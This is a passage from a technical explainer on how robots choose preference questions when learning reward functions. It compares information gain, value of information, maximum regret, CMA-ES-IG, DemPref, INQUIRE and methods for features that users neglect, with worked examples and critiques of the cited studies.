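Information gain is practical for a reward of the form w·Φ because the reward has only a few weights, which the system can easily sample. A neural network reward needs no list of features, but it may have thousands of parameters, and keeping a belief over all of them takes a lot of computation. Even the fairly small networks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) have a layer with 64 × 64 = 4,096 parameters. A normal distribution over that layer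 alone would require a covariance matrix with more than 16 million entries.

Zhou and Biyik reduce the problem to 200 dimensions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on a small set of labelled comparisons and extracts the 200 main directions in which the parameters change. It then keeps a normal distribution over positions along these directions and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. To score a question, the method samples 100 positions, converts each into a full network, and applies the usual formula for information gain.

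The researchers tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks that involved simulated walking, robot hands and mazes, with 60 questions per task and simulated answers. On average, it predicted held-out answers at least as well as four established ways of representing uncertainty in neural networks. It ran about 5 times faster than a group of separately trained networks and more than 40 times faster than the slowest alternative, mainly because it processes only the latest answer instead of retraining on all of them.

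All five methods performed at least as well with information gain as with random questions. This was not true of two other popular scores, the disagreement between sampled networks and the entropy of the predicted answer, which is only the first term of information gain. A prediction can be uncertain because the networks disagree or because they all assign the answers equal probabilities, and entropy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Volume removal showed the same problem with much smaller models.

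Sixty questions is still six times a budget of ten, not counting the initial training comparisons. Zhou and Biyik report that the method also works without those comparisons if it uses random directions instead of learned ones. The single normal distribution assumes one consistent annotator, and none of the five methods predicted answers from a crowd of people well. Zhou and Biyik also leave open whether 200 directions, or a similarly small number, would be enough for a reward model as large as those used with current language models.

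## Choosing questions that improve the resulting behaviour

Information gain ignores what the system will do with the weights. The argument for judging questions by behaviour instead has four steps:

1. The user experiences the system's behaviour and never sees its estimate of the weights.
2. Many different weight vectors lead to the same best trajectory.
3. An answer that only separates such vectors leaves the behaviour unchanged.
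4. The budget is small, so a question with no other use is wasted.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, give evidence for step 2. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were evenly spread, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

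A question can provide information without improving the delivery robot's behaviour. In the new building, the robot has to choose between the fast route (1, 0), the middle route (0.75, 0.6) and the careful route (0, 1). Suppose earlier answers have left only two candidate weight vectors, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which are equally likely. A question that told them apart perfectly would yield one bit of information, but the user would gain nothing because the middle route is best under both.

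One reply is that step 3 holds only for a known set of tasks. If the middle route closes, the robot should take the fast route for the first candidate and the careful one for the second. It can then expect a reward of 0.80 with the extra bit and 0.70 without it. A designer who expects the route to be closed one day in ten can include this in the calculation, which makes the bit worth 0.01 per day on average. Without such a forecast, reducing uncertainty about all the weights is a reasonable fallback.

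The other reply is that judging a question by its effect on behaviour can take more computation than calculating its information gain. The system has to know the best behaviour under many different weights, and finding each one may be a hard planning problem. To calculate information gain, it needs only the features of the options in the question.

### Expected value of information

Decision theory provides the most direct rule, which Chajewska and colleagues already used for prenatal testing: ask the question that most improves the expected outcome of the decision. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it in two steps. Let V be the expected reward of the best trajectory under a given belief. With a linear reward, this is

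V(belief) = max over T of (mean weights)·Φ(T)

The value of a question is then the average V after the answer, minus V now:

value = Σ P(q) V(belief after answer q) − V(current belief)

With all four original candidates equally likely, the delivery robot would take the middle route, which has an expected reward of 0.810. If it first asks about A and B, with β = 1, it keeps the middle route after the answer A, with an expected reward of 0.840, and switches to the careful route after the answer B, with an expected reward of 0.800. The two answers are equally likely, so asking the question raises the expected reward by 0.010, to 0.820.

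All of this improvement comes from the switch. If the robot kept the middle route whatever the answer, its expected reward would be 0.840 or 0.780 with equal probability, which averages to the original 0.810. An answer can raise the expected reward only if it changes the decision. Knowing the weights exactly would raise the expected reward to about 0.97, so this question achieves about 6% of the possible improvement, even though it provides 0.25 bits, about 13% of the two bits needed to identify the user.

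The table compares it with three other questions, for a user with β = 1 and for one who never makes mistakes.

| Question | Bits, β = 1 | Value, β = 1 | Bits, no mistakes | Value, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.25 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| B or C | 0.08 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Fast or careful | 0.08 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Middle or careful | 0.03 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

When the user is perfectly reliable, the two rules select different questions. Information gain is highest for questions that split the candidates evenly, such as "fast or careful?". Value of information is highest for "middle or careful?", which splits them three to one but identifies the user with weights (0, 1), who would lose the most on the middle route.

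The zeros in the third column point to a serious weakness in the rule. "B or C" and "fast or careful" are each worth nothing alone, because no single answer would change the choice of the middle route. Asked together, they are worth 0.016, more than "A or B". Boutilier objects to looking only one question ahead for this reason. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012), which uses the rule to choose which product a user should rate next, also warns that the one-step calculation can mislead. When answers are noisy and one route is a safe compromise, every available question may be worth zero under the rule, which then gives no guidance, whereas information gain still ranks the questions.

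When a question is chosen by value of information, the options it asks about are also good ones to offer the user. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) scores a set of options by its expected utility of selection, the average reward the user would get from their favourite option in the set. For the middle and careful routes, this is (0.75 + 0.96 + 0.93 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.91, which is also the expected reward after a perfectly reliable user has answered the question. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) notes that the best question and the best recommendation coincide under several natural models of how people answer, as long as the questions are about whole items.

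The score also makes the search easier. If the user makes no mistakes, adding one option at a time produces a set whose score is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible for a set of that size. But the system still needs a list of options to choose from. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) cites a value-of-information method that handles up to hundreds of thousands of listed alternatives, then addresses problems with too many solutions to list. There are usually too many possible robot motions to list, too.

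### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith avoid part of this computation by looking for the worst mistake the system could still make. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample a set of weight vectors and find the best trajectory for each.
2. For every pair of vectors u and v, calculate how much a user with weights u would lose on v's best trajectory, and the reverse.
3. Add the two losses and multiply by the probabilities of u and v under the current belief.
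4. Ask the user to compare the two trajectories of the pair with the highest score.

The original version measures a loss as the ratio of two costs. This makes the result depend on where the cost scale starts, since going from 1 to 2 doubles the cost, while going from 101 to 102 hardly changes the ratio. The later study of scale feedback by Wilde and colleagues uses a difference in reward instead:

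score(u, v) = P(u) P(v) [ u·(Φ(T_u) − Φ(T_v)) + v·(Φ(T_v) − Φ(T_u)) ]

T_u and T_v are the best trajectories for u and v. In the new building, a user with weights (1, 0) would lose 1 on the careful route, and a user with weights (0, 1) would lose 1 on the fast route. Each candidate has probability 0.25, so the pair scores 2/16 = 0.125. The next best pair scores 0.048, so the robot asks the user to choose between the fast and careful routes. Candidates (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) share a best route and score zero, so the robot would never ask a question just to separate them.

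However, the table shows that this question has no immediate value when β = 1. The rule selects a pair of users who would be badly hurt if one were mistaken for the other, even if a compromise such as the middle route already protects both. This is a flaw when only one question is left. Over several questions it may be an advantage, because the rule can still choose questions whose answers could together change the decision when no single answer could.

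The researchers compared maximum regret with the information-gain strategy from *Asking Easy Questions* on three tasks, with 200 simulated runs per task and ten questions per run. The first task used four features to describe a car driving in traffic, and the second added others such as acceleration and distance travelled. In the third, a mobile robot crossed a site with 18 areas that the user wanted it to seek out or avoid, which gave 19 features including travel time. The main measure was path error, the user's loss relative to the best path.

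| Task | Information gain | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Car, four features | Slightly lower path error in the last two questions | Lower path error from question 2 to 8 |
| Car, more features | Median path error about 0.05 after ten questions, upper range to 0.2 | Mean and median close to 0 after eight |
| Mobile robot | Median 0 after eight questions, but mean still about 0.15 | Nearly all runs at 0 after five, mean about 0.05 |

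In the four-feature task, information gain estimated the weights more accurately than maximum regret, but the final behaviour was about equally good. For the mobile robot, both strategies estimated the weights equally poorly, but maximum regret found much better paths. These results support steps 2 and 3 of the argument. Both strategies used the same paths for the mobile robot, so different sets of options do not seem to explain the results. In the driving tasks, information gain chose among random paths, but the researchers report that giving it optimal paths made no difference.

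Maximum regret's questions were also easier for simulated users in some tasks. In the four-feature task, they picked the better option with a probability of 0.94 under maximum regret and 0.84 under information gain. With more features, the probabilities were 0.96 and 0.92, and for the mobile robot both were 0.99. Maximum regret does not model users' mistakes when it chooses a pair, but large losses mean large reward gaps, which make the choice clearer. The study had no human participants, so we don't know whether real people would find these questions easier.

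To see whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, the researchers generated 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users and tested them with the other car in five new starting positions. Path error in the tests correlated strongly with path error in training (0.92) but only weakly with weight error (0.28). With more driving features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. Wilde and Alonso-Mora later found a correlation of only 0.48 in driving, so 0.92 is probably a favourable case.

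For the mobile robot, neither error predicted performance when the start and goal changed. Each feature described one area, so an estimate could be perfect for one trip but contain no information about areas the robot hadn't needed to cross. Maximum regret did best in this task partly because it ignored those areas. If the robot later makes other trips, it will need new questions.

### Learning the weights only up to an equivalence

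Ellis and colleagues accept the argument against information gain but object that maximum regret requires a planner that can optimize a trajectory for any reward. Their generalized acquisition function lets the designer decide which differences between rewards matter by supplying a function f(w, w′) that is high when two weight vectors are equivalent for the purpose at hand.

Ideally, the system would ask the question that makes its estimate most similar to the true weights according to f. Since it doesn't know the true weights, it draws two weight vectors from the belief and lets one stand in for the truth. The best question is the one after which two such draws are most similar on average:

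score = Σ_q E[ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′) ] / P(q)

E is the average over pairs drawn from the current belief. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which updates the belief by multiplying the probability of each vector by P(q | w) / P(q). A pair of draws has two such factors. Multiplying by the probability that the user gives answer q cancels one P(q) and leaves the other in the denominator. The system can therefore score every question with one set of samples from the current belief, without drawing new ones for each possible answer.

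For the delivery robot, suppose f is 1 when two candidates have the same best route in the new building and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two randomly drawn candidates have the same best route with probability 0.375. Asking about A and B raises this to 0.448, and asking about fast and careful raises it to 0.402. A question can raise this probability even if its answer would not immediately change the decision, but separating (0.8, 0.6) from (0.6, 0.8) does not raise it, because both have the same best route.

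This f still requires the best route for each candidate. Ellis and colleagues tested three alternatives that avoid planning:

- **Log-likelihood** checks whether each reward predicts the choices that the other would make on a reference set of questions.
- **EPIC distance** compares two reward functions after removing differences that can't affect which policy is best.
- **ρ-projection** turns each reward into choice probabilities over a reference list of trajectories and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

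The reference questions and trajectories should come from the environment where the system will operate, even if the user answers questions about a different one. This partly addresses the objection about future tasks, provided the designer can supply representative examples.

All three experiments involved such a transfer. In a synthetic task with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the target domain. In a feeding task, the system asked about one model of robot arm and had to learn where a different model should hold the spoon. In a language task, simulated users compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, and the system had to judge comments from a philosophy forum. The reward in this task combined 11 scores for properties such as sentiment, readability and relevance.

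In every task, log-likelihood and ρ-projection both beat information gain on the log-likelihood and ρ-projection measures. EPIC distance also did so in the feeding task. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85%. Choosing f to match the final measure didn't always help. In the language task, log-likelihood eventually did better than ρ-projection even on the ρ-projection measure.

However, the only other strategy tested was information gain, which had no information about the target domain. Some of the advantage may therefore come from knowing where the system would be used, and a version of maximum regret could also use that knowledge. The answers came from simulated users with random weights, even in the task with real Reddit comments, and about 95% of the answers agreed with the user's reward.

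The theory is also incomplete. Information gain is a special case of the new rule only if f is the logarithm of the updated belief, which doesn't compare two rewards. Ellis and colleagues' guarantee for choosing one question at a time requires a form of diminishing returns after every answer. They acknowledge that common query strategies lack this property, and they don't prove it for the three functions they tested.

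### Why informative questions can show poor behaviour

So far the user's reward has counted only after the last question. But users also watch every option they are asked about, and choosing questions by information gain can show them options that no user would want.

Dennler and colleagues explain this geometrically. Suppose every trajectory's features lie within a distance of 1 from zero, and the current estimate has length 1. The best trajectory then has an estimated reward of 1. Information gain favours options that have equal estimated rewards, so that the answer is hard to predict, and that are far apart, so that the user can answer reliably. Two options that best meet both conditions are at opposite ends of a line through zero, a distance of 2 apart. The line is at right angles to the estimate, so each option has an estimated reward of zero.

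Early in learning, the estimate may be far from the true weights, so one of these options could still be very good for the user. As the estimate improves, the true rewards of both options approach zero.

Two options can tie at an estimated reward of 0.8 each, so ties alone don't cause the problem. But those options can be at most 1.2 apart, which makes the user's answer less reliable. Maximising information gain therefore favours options that are farther apart, even though their rewards are lower. The effect also depends on the available trajectories. When the delivery robot asks about A and B, both have an expected reward of 1.20, which is lower than C's 1.56 but still well above zero.

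### CMA-ES-IG

CMA-ES, the direct search method described earlier, has the opposite problem: its options improve but are often too similar to rank. CMA-ES-IG combines the two approaches:

1. Draw many points in feature space from a normal distribution.
2. Group them into n clusters and show the user a trajectory for the centre of each.
3. Ask the user to rank the n trajectories.
4. Update the belief over weights by Bayes' rule.
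5. Move and reshape the normal distribution towards the trajectories that the user ranked highest, and repeat.

The clusters keep the options distinct, and the moving distribution improves them. Despite the "IG" in its name, the method never calculates information gain in this form, and the belief does not affect the next question. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version, which starts from the information-gain formula but replaces it with a similar clustering step to save computation.

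In the main simulation, 100 users each ranked four trajectories 30 times. The table gives averages over the whole sequence, where quality is the average true reward of the options shown.

| Number of features | Alignment, information gain | Alignment, CMA-ES | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | Quality, information gain | Quality, CMA-ES | Quality, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
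| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Information gain learned the weights significantly better than CMA-ES-IG with 4 and 8 features, but significantly worse with 16 and 32. The worse results are surprising because information gain is designed to learn about the weights. The search for the best question may become too hard with many features, since it took 6.3 seconds per question with 32 features, compared with about 5 milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG. The experiment doesn't show whether the problem was this search or the rule of choosing questions by information gain.

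The zeros for quality slightly exaggerate how bad the options were, because two options with opposite rewards always average zero, even if one is excellent. The reward of the best option in each question would show more clearly what the user had to choose from.

Dennler and colleagues then simulated four tasks with four features each: landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face, and designing its voice. CMA-ES-IG again showed the best options in all four. They also report that CMA-ES-IG's alignment and regret were at most 0.03 worse than those of the other methods. For the voice task, however, alignment is 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain in the main results, a difference of 0.05, but 0.93 and 0.94 in the appendix. The claim of near-equal accuracy is therefore doubtful for that task.

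In the user study, 14 people taught a JACO robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to express happiness, sadness or anger through gestures. They ranked three trajectories at a time and used all three methods in both tasks, without knowing the methods' names. After a pilot study showed that people wanted to refer back to earlier trajectories, the researchers added a space to the interface for saving a favourite.

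| Average rating | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted to me (0–8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use (0–8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall rank (0 = last, 2 = first) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Participants agreed more strongly that their teaching had made the robot more competent when they used CMA-ES-IG than when they used information gain (p = .009) or CMA-ES (p = .033). They also found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than CMA-ES (p = .016), but not significantly easier than information gain. Overall, they ranked CMA-ES-IG first and information gain last. Information gain came last even though participants could press a button at any time to watch the robot's predicted best trajectory, which let them check its progress without relying on the options in the questions.

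The participants were university students aged 19 to 32, and the study measured how they felt about the teaching process but did not compare how well the final behaviours suited them. The handover task had four learned features and the gesture task six, and in the simulations information gain was more accurate with that many features. Participants may therefore have preferred a method that learned their weights slightly less accurately. That method could still be worthwhile if visible progress persuades people to keep answering, but a user who has already agreed to answer ten questions may benefit more from the more accurate estimate.

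## Choosing the kind of question as well as its content

The query strategies described so far use a single interaction mode and choose only which options to show. A system that can also request demonstrations, corrections or approvals has to decide which mode to use next. The simplest solution is to fix the order of the modes in advance.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a method that uses two kinds of input in a fixed order. The user first demonstrates the task, which gives the robot a starting belief about the reward weights, and then answers comparisons that refine it.

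The argument for asking for demonstrations before comparisons is that demonstrations find roughly the right region of weights fast, and comparisons then narrow it quickly. Demonstrations are imprecise because people struggle to steer a robot arm with many joints. Comparisons are accurate but carry little information, so a robot that uses only comparisons takes a long time to find the right region.

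DemPref also keeps the demonstration as an option in later questions. The user ranks it against two new trajectories, and the favourite is carried into the next question. At least one option is therefore always reasonably good, which avoids much of the problem that Dennler and colleagues found with informative questions.

In simulation, DemPref learned faster than a method that used only comparisons. Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a Fetch robot arm a reaching task, which took each person about 30 minutes. Participants rated DemPref as more successful than learning from demonstrations alone, and preferred to use it. The user study had no group that gave only comparisons, so it doesn't show how much the demonstrations helped real users.

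*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) replaced volume removal with information gain and offered a proof that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A fixed set of answers provides the same total information in any order. But the robot chooses its comparisons, and it can use earlier demonstrations to ask about what remains uncertain. Starting with demonstrations should therefore provide at least as much information as starting with comparisons.

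The proof works for a single comparison, because the robot picks the best one for its current belief. With several comparisons, the whole series chosen after the demonstrations would have to be at least as good as the series chosen without them. Choosing one question at a time doesn't guarantee this, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that information gain lacks the property needed to guarantee it. The theorem also treats the demonstrations as fixed, so it can't be used to decide how many of a robot's ten questions should be demonstrations.

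A more practical problem is how both papers compute the starting belief. They multiply the initial belief in w by exp(β w·Φ) for each demonstration, but don't divide by the sum of this term over all the motions the user could have demonstrated, which differs between users. In the soup task, Ana cares only about speed, and Ben cares somewhat more about steadiness. With β = 1, Ana would demonstrate rush 66% of the time and Ben 11%, so this demonstration should favour Ana by 6 to 1. Now suppose the designer adds 3 to the steadiness of every motion. Neither user's choices change, but the shortened formula now favours Ben by 2.2 to 1. The belief therefore depends on where the designer places the zero of each feature.

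### How INQUIRE chooses a mode

INQUIRE chooses the mode anew for every question. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm to optimize a general form of information gain across several modes. Each round has six steps:

1. Sample a set of trajectories from the robot's current starting state by choosing actions at random.
2. Compute exp(β w·Φ) for every sampled trajectory and every sampled weight vector.
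3. For each mode, use these numbers to calculate the probability of every answer to every possible question, and find the question with the highest information gain.
4. Divide each mode's highest gain by the logarithm of that mode's cost, and pick the mode with the best result.
5. Ask the question and add the answer to the record.
6. Fit a new set of weight vectors to all the answers so far.

Step 2 keeps the calculation manageable because all four modes share the same numbers. If the designer gives every mode the same cost, step 4 picks the most informative question.

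In step 6, the algorithm starts each weight vector at a random point and moves it towards the weights that best explain the answers, rather than performing a Bayesian update. If it continued until the fit stopped improving, the vectors would tend to converge, and the robot would seem to have nothing left to learn. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) explains that the researchers stopped the fitting early to keep the vectors spread out. The estimated value of every question therefore depends partly on when the fitting stops.

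### Which modes it chose

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks with 20 questions each. The table shows its choices when all modes had the same cost.

| Task | Features | What a trajectory is | Modes chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter estimation | 8 | A candidate weight vector | Corrections for the first 14–18 questions, then comparisons |
| Linear dynamical system | 8 | A series of control inputs that moves a robot towards a goal pose | One demonstration, then comparisons |
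| Lunar Lander | 4 | A descent to the landing pad | One demonstration, then comparisons with an occasional demonstration |
| Pizza topping | 4 | The position of the next topping | One demonstration, then comparisons |

The researchers disabled demonstrations in parameter estimation because a demonstration would have revealed the true weights. With costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for an approval, INQUIRE selected more approval questions. It used them at the start in the linear system, in the middle in parameter estimation, and at intervals in Lunar Lander.

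The baselines were four learners that each used a single mode, and a version of DemPref that collected three demonstrations and then chose comparisons by volume removal. INQUIRE had the best average accuracy and task performance across the tasks. Its lead was clearest when all 20 questions had to start from the same state. A user who repeats a task from the same state will do almost the same thing each time, so a second demonstration adds little. Demonstrations from different starting states can each reveal a different trade-off.

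In three of the four tasks, however, INQUIRE chose almost the same order as DemPref. Its advantage over DemPref there could come from using fewer demonstrations or from replacing volume removal with information gain, rather than from choosing the mode at every step. The study didn't include a baseline with one demonstration followed by comparisons chosen by information gain, which would have separated these explanations.

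The teacher was also simulated and made no random mistakes. It demonstrated the best trajectory in its own random sample and approved any trajectory whose reward reached the 75th percentile of that sample. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that real mistakes would affect the modes differently. A slightly clumsy demonstration still contains useful information, but the robot learns the opposite of what the user meant from a mistaken approval. INQUIRE nevertheless used β = 20 for every mode. With real people, the best choice of mode could depend heavily on how reliable each person is in each mode.

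Callaghan later tested a related system with people, on the pizza and Lunar Lander tasks. In the Lunar Lander simulations, it had mostly asked for demonstrations, but with people it used a more varied mix of modes. The mix changed because the system used in the user study chose from a stored list of trajectories instead of generating new ones. When Callaghan repeated the simulations with that list, the mix of modes was similar to the one in the study. The system's choice of mode can therefore depend on which trajectories are available as well as on what it needs to learn about the user.

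### What the costs do

INQUIRE divides the information a question provides by the logarithm of its cost, which reduces the effect of cost differences. A demonstration costs four times as much as an approval (20 rather than 5), but log 20 / log 5 is only 1.86, so the algorithm chooses the demonstration if it provides about 1.9 times as much information. A comparison costs twice as much as an approval and needs to provide about 1.4 times as much information.

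The logarithm also makes the result depend on the unit of cost. Suppose cost is the time an answer takes, with 5 seconds for an approval and 20 seconds for a demonstration. In milliseconds, the costs are 5,000 and 20,000, and the demonstration needs to provide only 1.16 times as much information as the approval to be chosen. In minutes, both costs are below 1 and their logarithms are negative, so INQUIRE would favour modes whose best questions provide little information.

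If the user has agreed to answer K questions of any kind, the system can ignore how much time or effort each question takes and pick the most informative one. If the limit is instead on the user's total time or effort, information per unit of time or effort is a better guide, so a question that takes four times as much must provide four times as much information to be an equally good choice.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost from the information gain instead, so the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. A baseline in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), which chooses between asking about preferences and asking for a demonstration of a skill, has the same difficulty and uses a tuned factor to put costs and gains on the same scale. Subtraction at least makes this judgement explicit, whereas with the logarithm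 it is implicit in the choice of units.

### Why corrections can look too informative

The other weak point is the formula for corrections. It compares each possible correction only with the motion the robot showed, so the probabilities of all the possible corrections can add up to far more than 1, as in the soup task.

The technical appendix, which Callaghan reprints, confirms that INQUIRE uses this formula to choose questions as well as to learn from the answers. But the appendix's derivation of information gain has a step that is valid only if the answer probabilities add up to 1. For corrections they don't, so the result is not a number of bits, and comparing it with the gains of other modes is unjustified.

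The appendix uses a more careful formula for approvals, which compares the shown motion with the average of the others instead of their total. Under this formula, Ben approves of the gentle motion 63% of the time. But INQUIRE still uses the original formula to update the weights, and that formula gives only 36%.

The soup task shows how much the correction formula matters. The table assumes that the user is equally likely to be Ana or Ben and that β = 1. The third column follows the published formulas. The fourth uses a later correction formula from Callaghan, which compares the corrected motion with all possible motions so that the probabilities add up to 1. The last two columns divide the fourth by the natural logarithm of the cost and by the cost itself.

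| Mode | Best question | Published score | Information (bits) | Bits ÷ log cost | Bits ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Show me the task | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.105 | 0.016 |
| Correction | Change rush | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| Comparison | Rush or crawl? | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Approval | Is rush acceptable? | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.167 | 0.054 |

With the published formulas, the robot would ask for a correction. With proper probabilities, it would ask for a comparison, or for an approval if it divided by the cost itself.

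The published score for corrections also grows with the number of trajectories in the sample, because every possible correction adds to it. If the robot's list contained two copies of each motion, the score for correcting rush would double to 1.13, while the other modes' scores would stay the same. No question can provide 1.13 bits here, because telling two equally likely users apart requires only one bit.

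The inflated score could also explain the long run of corrections in parameter estimation, which Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret as a sign that corrections are more useful until the robot has a good estimate. But with a large sample of trajectories, the formula should favour corrections in the other tasks too, and INQUIRE mostly chose comparisons there. The software may have scaled the scores in some way that the paper doesn't mention. Either way, the experiments are weak evidence about when a robot should ask for corrections.

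Callaghan's later formula makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it treats a correction exactly like a demonstration. The motion the robot shows no longer affects the probabilities, so the formula can't help the robot decide which motion to show. A better model would allow every correction the user could make and account for the effort of moving the arm away from the motion shown.

### Asking for better demonstrations

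Both DemPref and INQUIRE treat a demonstration as evidence about every feature. But somebody who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pay little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for finding these neglected features and asking the user to demonstrate them again.

The method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the cup is upright in all of them but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the user was probably controlling the angle and neglecting the distance. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate many trajectories to measure how much each feature varies when someone controls it and when nobody does. The method then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the demonstrations. A language model removes features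 that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

High variation can also mean that the user doesn't care about a feature, and the robot can't tell indifference from inattention using the demonstrations alone. It therefore names the feature, says it is uncertain about it, and asks for more demonstrations that take that feature into account. When the robot learns from all the demonstrations, it gives each feature its own rationality parameter. The first demonstrations then count mainly as evidence about the features the user controlled well, and the new ones as evidence about the features the robot named.

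In simulations with a robot arm carrying coffee, the robot received 10 demonstrations and then up to five more. When the user had neglected one of four features, the method recovered the reward better than requests about randomly chosen features did. But when the neglected feature was distance from the table, the robot performed well from the start, because motions that did well on the other three features often stayed close to the table anyway.

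Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm by hand. Merker and colleagues told them the four goals of the task, so the study measured how well participants could convey a known preference. In each of three conditions, every participant gave three new demonstrations for each of two tasks. Beforehand, they received no guidance, watched the robot's current behaviour, or heard which feature the robot was uncertain about.

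| Guidance before the new demonstrations | Average change in reward | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Hearing which feature was uncertain | +0.021 | 25.6 |

The change in reward is measured on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set. Only the explanation led to an improvement. The gain was small, but significantly better than in the other conditions (p < .001). Three more demonstrations without an explanation made the estimate worse on average.

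Most of this benefit depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When it assumed users were equally rational about all features, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward, by 0.017. When it assumed in every condition that users had focused on the neglected feature, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore help mainly because it gives the robot a good reason to make that assumption. People who received an explanation also controlled the other features less tightly in their demonstrations. But the robot always named the correct feature in this study, and a wrong diagnosis would make the assumption harmful.

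Workload didn't differ significantly between the conditions (p = .48). Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

### Asking comparisons about neglected features

Asking for another demonstration means more work for a user who has already struggled to convey the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons instead.

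The robot starts from the corrected belief introduced earlier, which the researchers call an informed prior. It builds this prior by fitting a normal distribution to the belief from the demonstrations, then resetting the neglected features so that all values of their weights are equally plausible. A language model estimates how likely each of the other objects is to be irrelevant, and this estimate sets how strongly the robot pulls that object's weight towards zero.

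Almost all the remaining uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the unmodified information gain formula selects questions about them.

The robot can also tell the user which feature to focus on when comparing the trajectories, and then assume that the answer depends only on that feature. Suppose trajectory A passes farther from the laptop than B but tilts the cup more. A user told to focus on distance from the laptop picks A, and the robot learns about that feature without having to separate its effect from that of the tilt. However, the answer doesn't show how the user would trade distance from the laptop against tilt.

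Merker and colleagues simulated two arm tasks, carrying coffee past a laptop and carrying a utensil past a stove. They tested all 20 cases in which the demonstrations neglected one or two of the four relevant features. The comparison method used the unedited belief from the demonstrations and also chose questions by information gain. The informed prior's average advantage was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

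The improvement came from editing the belief, since using the normal distribution without edits gave worse results than the original belief. Correcting only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement. If the robot misdiagnoses a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and performs worse until the user's answers replace that estimate.

Explanations didn't always help in these simulations. With two neglected features, they made little difference. With one neglected feature, the reward rose quickly and then fell as the robot kept asking about a feature it already understood and learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. The obvious remedy is to direct the user's attention to more features as the robot becomes more certain, but the researchers haven't tested this yet.

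In a test of both ideas, 12 people answered ten comparisons for each of two coffee tasks under four conditions: with and without the informed prior, and with and without explanations. The prior and the explanations significantly improved the reward after ten questions (p < .001 for each), and using them together helped further (p = .002). Explanations also made questions easier to answer (p = .002) and their purpose clearer (p = .026), and reduced workload (p = .002).

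However, explanations didn't significantly improve how well people felt they could express what the robot needed to learn, and participants showed no significant preference among the four conditions. One said a cue about what to look at was helpful, while another liked balancing the features themselves. As in the first study, the researchers set the goals and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The results therefore show what the method can do when the robot knows exactly which features people neglected and all users want the same thing.

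Finally, Merker and colleagues compared the workload of the explained comparisons with that of the explained demonstrations in their earlier study. Each group had 12 people.

| Average workload rating | Comparisons | Demonstrations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | .002 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | .205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | .658 |

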